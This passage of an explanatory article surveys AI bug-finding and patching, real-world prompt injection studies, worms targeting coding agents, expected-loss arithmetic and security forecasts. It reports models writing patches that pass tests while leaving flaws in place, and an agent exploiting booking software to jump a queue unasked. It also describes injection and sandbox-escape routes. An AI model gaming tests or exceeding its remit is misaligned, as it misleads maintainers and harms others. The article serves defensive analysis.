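Repair is harder to speed up. Trail of Bits says that finding bugs "is now the easy part", and that the harder work is confirming each one, judging how serious it is and writing a fix that the maintainers will accept. By the end of that first week, the projects had merged 37 of the 64 proposed code changes. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library for Python, fixed eight issues within hours. Not every project can respond so fast. The maintainers of the download tool curl stopped paying for bug reports in January because they were receiving so many worthless ones. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that engineers therefore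 review each finding before a maintainer sees it.

Researchers disagree about whether AI can write the fixes too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password company 1Password asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Few patches met this standard. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to solve them.

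Trail of Bits replied that this benchmark "misrepresents AI patching" and published data on human and AI patches from its own work. Both sides have an interest in the answer; Trail of Bits, for example, works with OpenAI on this kind of repair. The two results may also describe different situations. Mierczuk and colleagues deliberately varied how correct and complete the models' information was, while the Trail of Bits engineers check findings and work directly with maintainers. Both models in the experiment have successors that may do better. An experienced reviewer still seems worthwhile in either case, because a patch that only appears to work could lead maintainers to stop investigating the flaw.

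Attackers can use the same abilities. Google writes that it may have prevented a wide-scale attack by discovering a group's exploit before the group could use it. Attackers also build tools faster with AI. One developer used it to write an 88,000-line attack framework in less than a week, according to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026).

It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Fixing a flaw protects everyone who updates, so attackers have to find another one to reach those users. This favours defenders in projects with active maintainers and automatic updates. Attackers have the advantage against abandoned plugins and against users who rarely update, because they can use a published fix to find the flaw.

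The same tools help much less with prompt injection, because there is usually no faulty code to fix. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red do help developers lower its success rate. If AI eventually removes ordinary bugs from agent frameworks, injection will make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

### Attacks on real users

Most of the evidence about prompt injection comes from researchers attacking test systems. To see what real attackers were doing, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, and published its findings in April 2026. The researchers first searched for common phrases, such as commands to ignore instructions. Most of these matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The researchers then used Gemini to flag text that seemed out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

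Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text meant to change an AI's tone. Some website owners wanted AI assistants to recommend their business or to leave the site alone. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages tried to steal data, and others contained commands to delete the reader's files, but these attempts were crude, and Google thought the deletion example was unlikely to succeed. Google found no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

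Google reported that malicious injections on web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the number of pages behind this percentage, so the rise could come from a small group of websites. At the same pace, the number of injections would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0).

Google's study probably misses the most dangerous attacks. A search for familiar phrases can't find an injection worded as a routine office procedure, and these often work best. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and contains no private email, which is how an attacker would reach the bookkeeper. The findings show that crude injections were common enough to find on the open web, but they don't establish that skilled ones were rare.

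Check Point Research cites another study, which scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 prompt injections, or roughly one per 78,000. About 70% were in parts of the page that visitors don't see. Some came from marketers and publishers rather than criminals. Other researchers confirmed ten injections on real websites that were meant to commit fraud, destroy data or steal access keys.

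Check Point's own security products also detected long malicious texts about five times as often in May 2026 as in March. The rate rose to nearly 1% of the prompts they observed, which implies about 0.2% in March. The rate for short malicious texts stayed roughly the same. Long texts are more typical of indirect injection, because an agent's input often includes whole documents and web pages.

This is consistent with a sharp rise in attacks, but it could have other causes. Agents were reading more long documents during those months, and a detector can mistake ordinary text for an attack. Check Point sells protection against such attacks and does not say how many of the detections were real or how many would have succeeded. Two months is also a short period for a trend. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing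 tools for this kind of attack, which makes a further rise more likely.

The clearest cases of real harm still involve ordinary malware aimed at agents. GlassWorm, a self-spreading program, hid in extensions for programmers and copied itself into MCP packages in more than 150 code repositories. Another worm planted itself in Claude Code and other AI programming tools as it moved between machines. Neither requires prompt injection, although both benefit from tools that load files automatically.

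### Expected loss

A lower success rate per attack does not necessarily mean less harm. The expected loss from attacks over a period is

*L* = *N* × *p* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of exposures, *p* is the success rate and *d* is the average loss per successful attack. An exposure here is one occasion on which an agent encounters an attack. If the success rate falls tenfold while exposures rise twentyfold, the number of successful attacks doubles, and so does the expected loss if each one costs the same.

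Whether an individual user is safer depends on why exposures rose. Suppose that 1,000 firms each receive 10 hostile emails a year and 2% of these succeed, for a total of 200 successful attacks. If the success rate then falls to 0.2% but the total number of hostile emails grows twentyfold, the total doubles to 400. The average firm would go from 0.2 successful attacks a year to 0.02 if the extra emails went to new firms, but to 0.4 if they all went to the original 1,000.

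| | Firms | Hostile emails per firm | Success rate | Successful attacks | Successful attacks per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 10 | 2% | 200 | 0.2 |
| More firms use agents | 20,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 400 | 0.02 |
| Attackers send more email | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 400 | 0.4 |

Suppose a model becomes ten times more resistant to attacks while the number of attempts grows twentyfold, so the total number of successful attacks doubles. If the attempts grew because more firms adopted agents, each firm is ten times safer. If they grew because attackers sent more email to the same firms, each firm can expect twice as many successful attacks. The developer could truthfully report the tenfold improvement in both cases.

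The size of the improvement is uncertain. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, it was about 18-fold in OpenAI's own test but about threefold in Gray Swan's. If Gray Swan's figure is right, a threefold rise in exposures would cancel the gain. Exposures would rise that much if the growth behind Google's 32% figure continued for a year and agents kept reading the same mix of pages.

Nobody has a good count of exposures, and even the number of OpenClaw servers that strangers can reach is disputed. Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) gives about 245,000, but this appears to be the sum of the counts Cyera reported from two search engines, and many servers probably appear in both.

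The loss per successful attack is easier for an owner to control. It falls when OpenClaw keeps passwords out of the model's context or when a firm gives its assistant only today's invoices, and rises when companies connect agents to customer records and production systems. More capable agents can also do more damage with the same access. TechSpot describes an Australian man who asked OpenClaw to book a gym class, and the agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to jump the queue without anyone telling it to. This case involved no attacker, so it would not appear in counts of exposures or in success rates from injection tests.

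An average also doesn't distinguish many small losses from one enormous one. A 0.1% chance of a worm that steals from a million users has the same expected number of victims as a thousand separate thefts. Users can insure against separate thefts fairly easily, but a worm would affect them all at once. Plugin4Shell shows how this could happen, since one mistake affected four of the most popular programming agents.

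### Forecasts and disagreements

Steinberger is the most optimistic about the process. He argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because its code was open, which let thousands of people look for flaws and gave large companies a reason to help. Tencent supplies full-time maintainers, and Nvidia contributed engineers early on. But he says that nothing that runs tools, holds credentials and installs plugins can be safe by default.

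Steinberger also thinks researchers judge OpenClaw unfairly. In *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and reported serious failures. He objects that they disabled the guardrails, allowed broad use of the shell and used no sandbox, then presented the results as typical of ordinary use. His complaint about the guardrails is fair, but OpenClaw's default setup has no sandbox and runs commands without asking, so the test was closer to ordinary use than he suggests.

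His argument is strongest for flaws in code, which many people can find and fix. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. He expects attacks to keep changing as agents become more automated and read more kinds of content. OpenAI's researchers are similarly cautious about Auto-review. Both views allow for large improvements, but they imply that a company has to keep paying for protection and that someone who stops updating an agent will gradually become easier to attack.

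Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor who called injection unsolved in June, is more pessimistic about the pace. Poireault quotes him saying that most organizations "are deploying agents faster than they can govern them". He also doubts that familiar controls will work as well for agents as they did for people. In some attacks, a list of permitted commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands he needed. In others, the agent's output changed the limits of its sandbox.

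Fogel therefore wants defenders to focus on limiting what a hijacked agent can do. He recommends credentials that expire quickly, monitoring that works as fast as the agent, and automatic ways to stop it. Steinberger also tells companies to restrict access, but the two differ on how much further bug fixing will help. Fogel thinks a flaw in the model's design will remain after the software around it has improved.

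On 8 January, Simon Willison made a more specific forecast in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026), predicting a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after NASA had become used to a known fault. Borrowing the idea from an essay by Johann Rehberger, Willison argues that people run agents with almost unlimited rights and, when nothing bad happens, conclude that doing so is safe. He thought the worst version would be a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to the software packages its victims publish.

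He admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing injection attack, and had been wrong each time. That record is evidence against an immediate disaster, but the risk could still be fairly high. If the chance of such an attack had been 50% in each half-year, the probability of six in a row without one would have been under 2%. With a 10% chance, it would have been 53%. The past is also an imperfect guide because agents had far fewer users and less access in 2023 than now.

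On the same day, Willison predicted that 2026 would be the year "we're finally going to solve sandboxing". He thought the technology existed and only needed to become easier to use. Sandboxes have improved, but the ones in Claude Code and OpenClaw are still off by default. Trail of Bits has also warned that a virtual machine alone may no longer contain a sufficiently advanced agent.

On the evidence up to early December, no incident clearly fits the disaster Willison forecast, though the forecast has less than a month to run. In August, he treated it as still open and said he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year. The two worms that Check Point describes come closest. They spread through packages and programming tools, as he had feared, but Check Point does not say that either one spread by prompt injection. Plugin4Shell could have caused damage on the scale he had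 in mind, but AIR Security disclosed a vulnerability, not an attack on users. Willison never said how much damage would count, so people could disagree about a borderline case.
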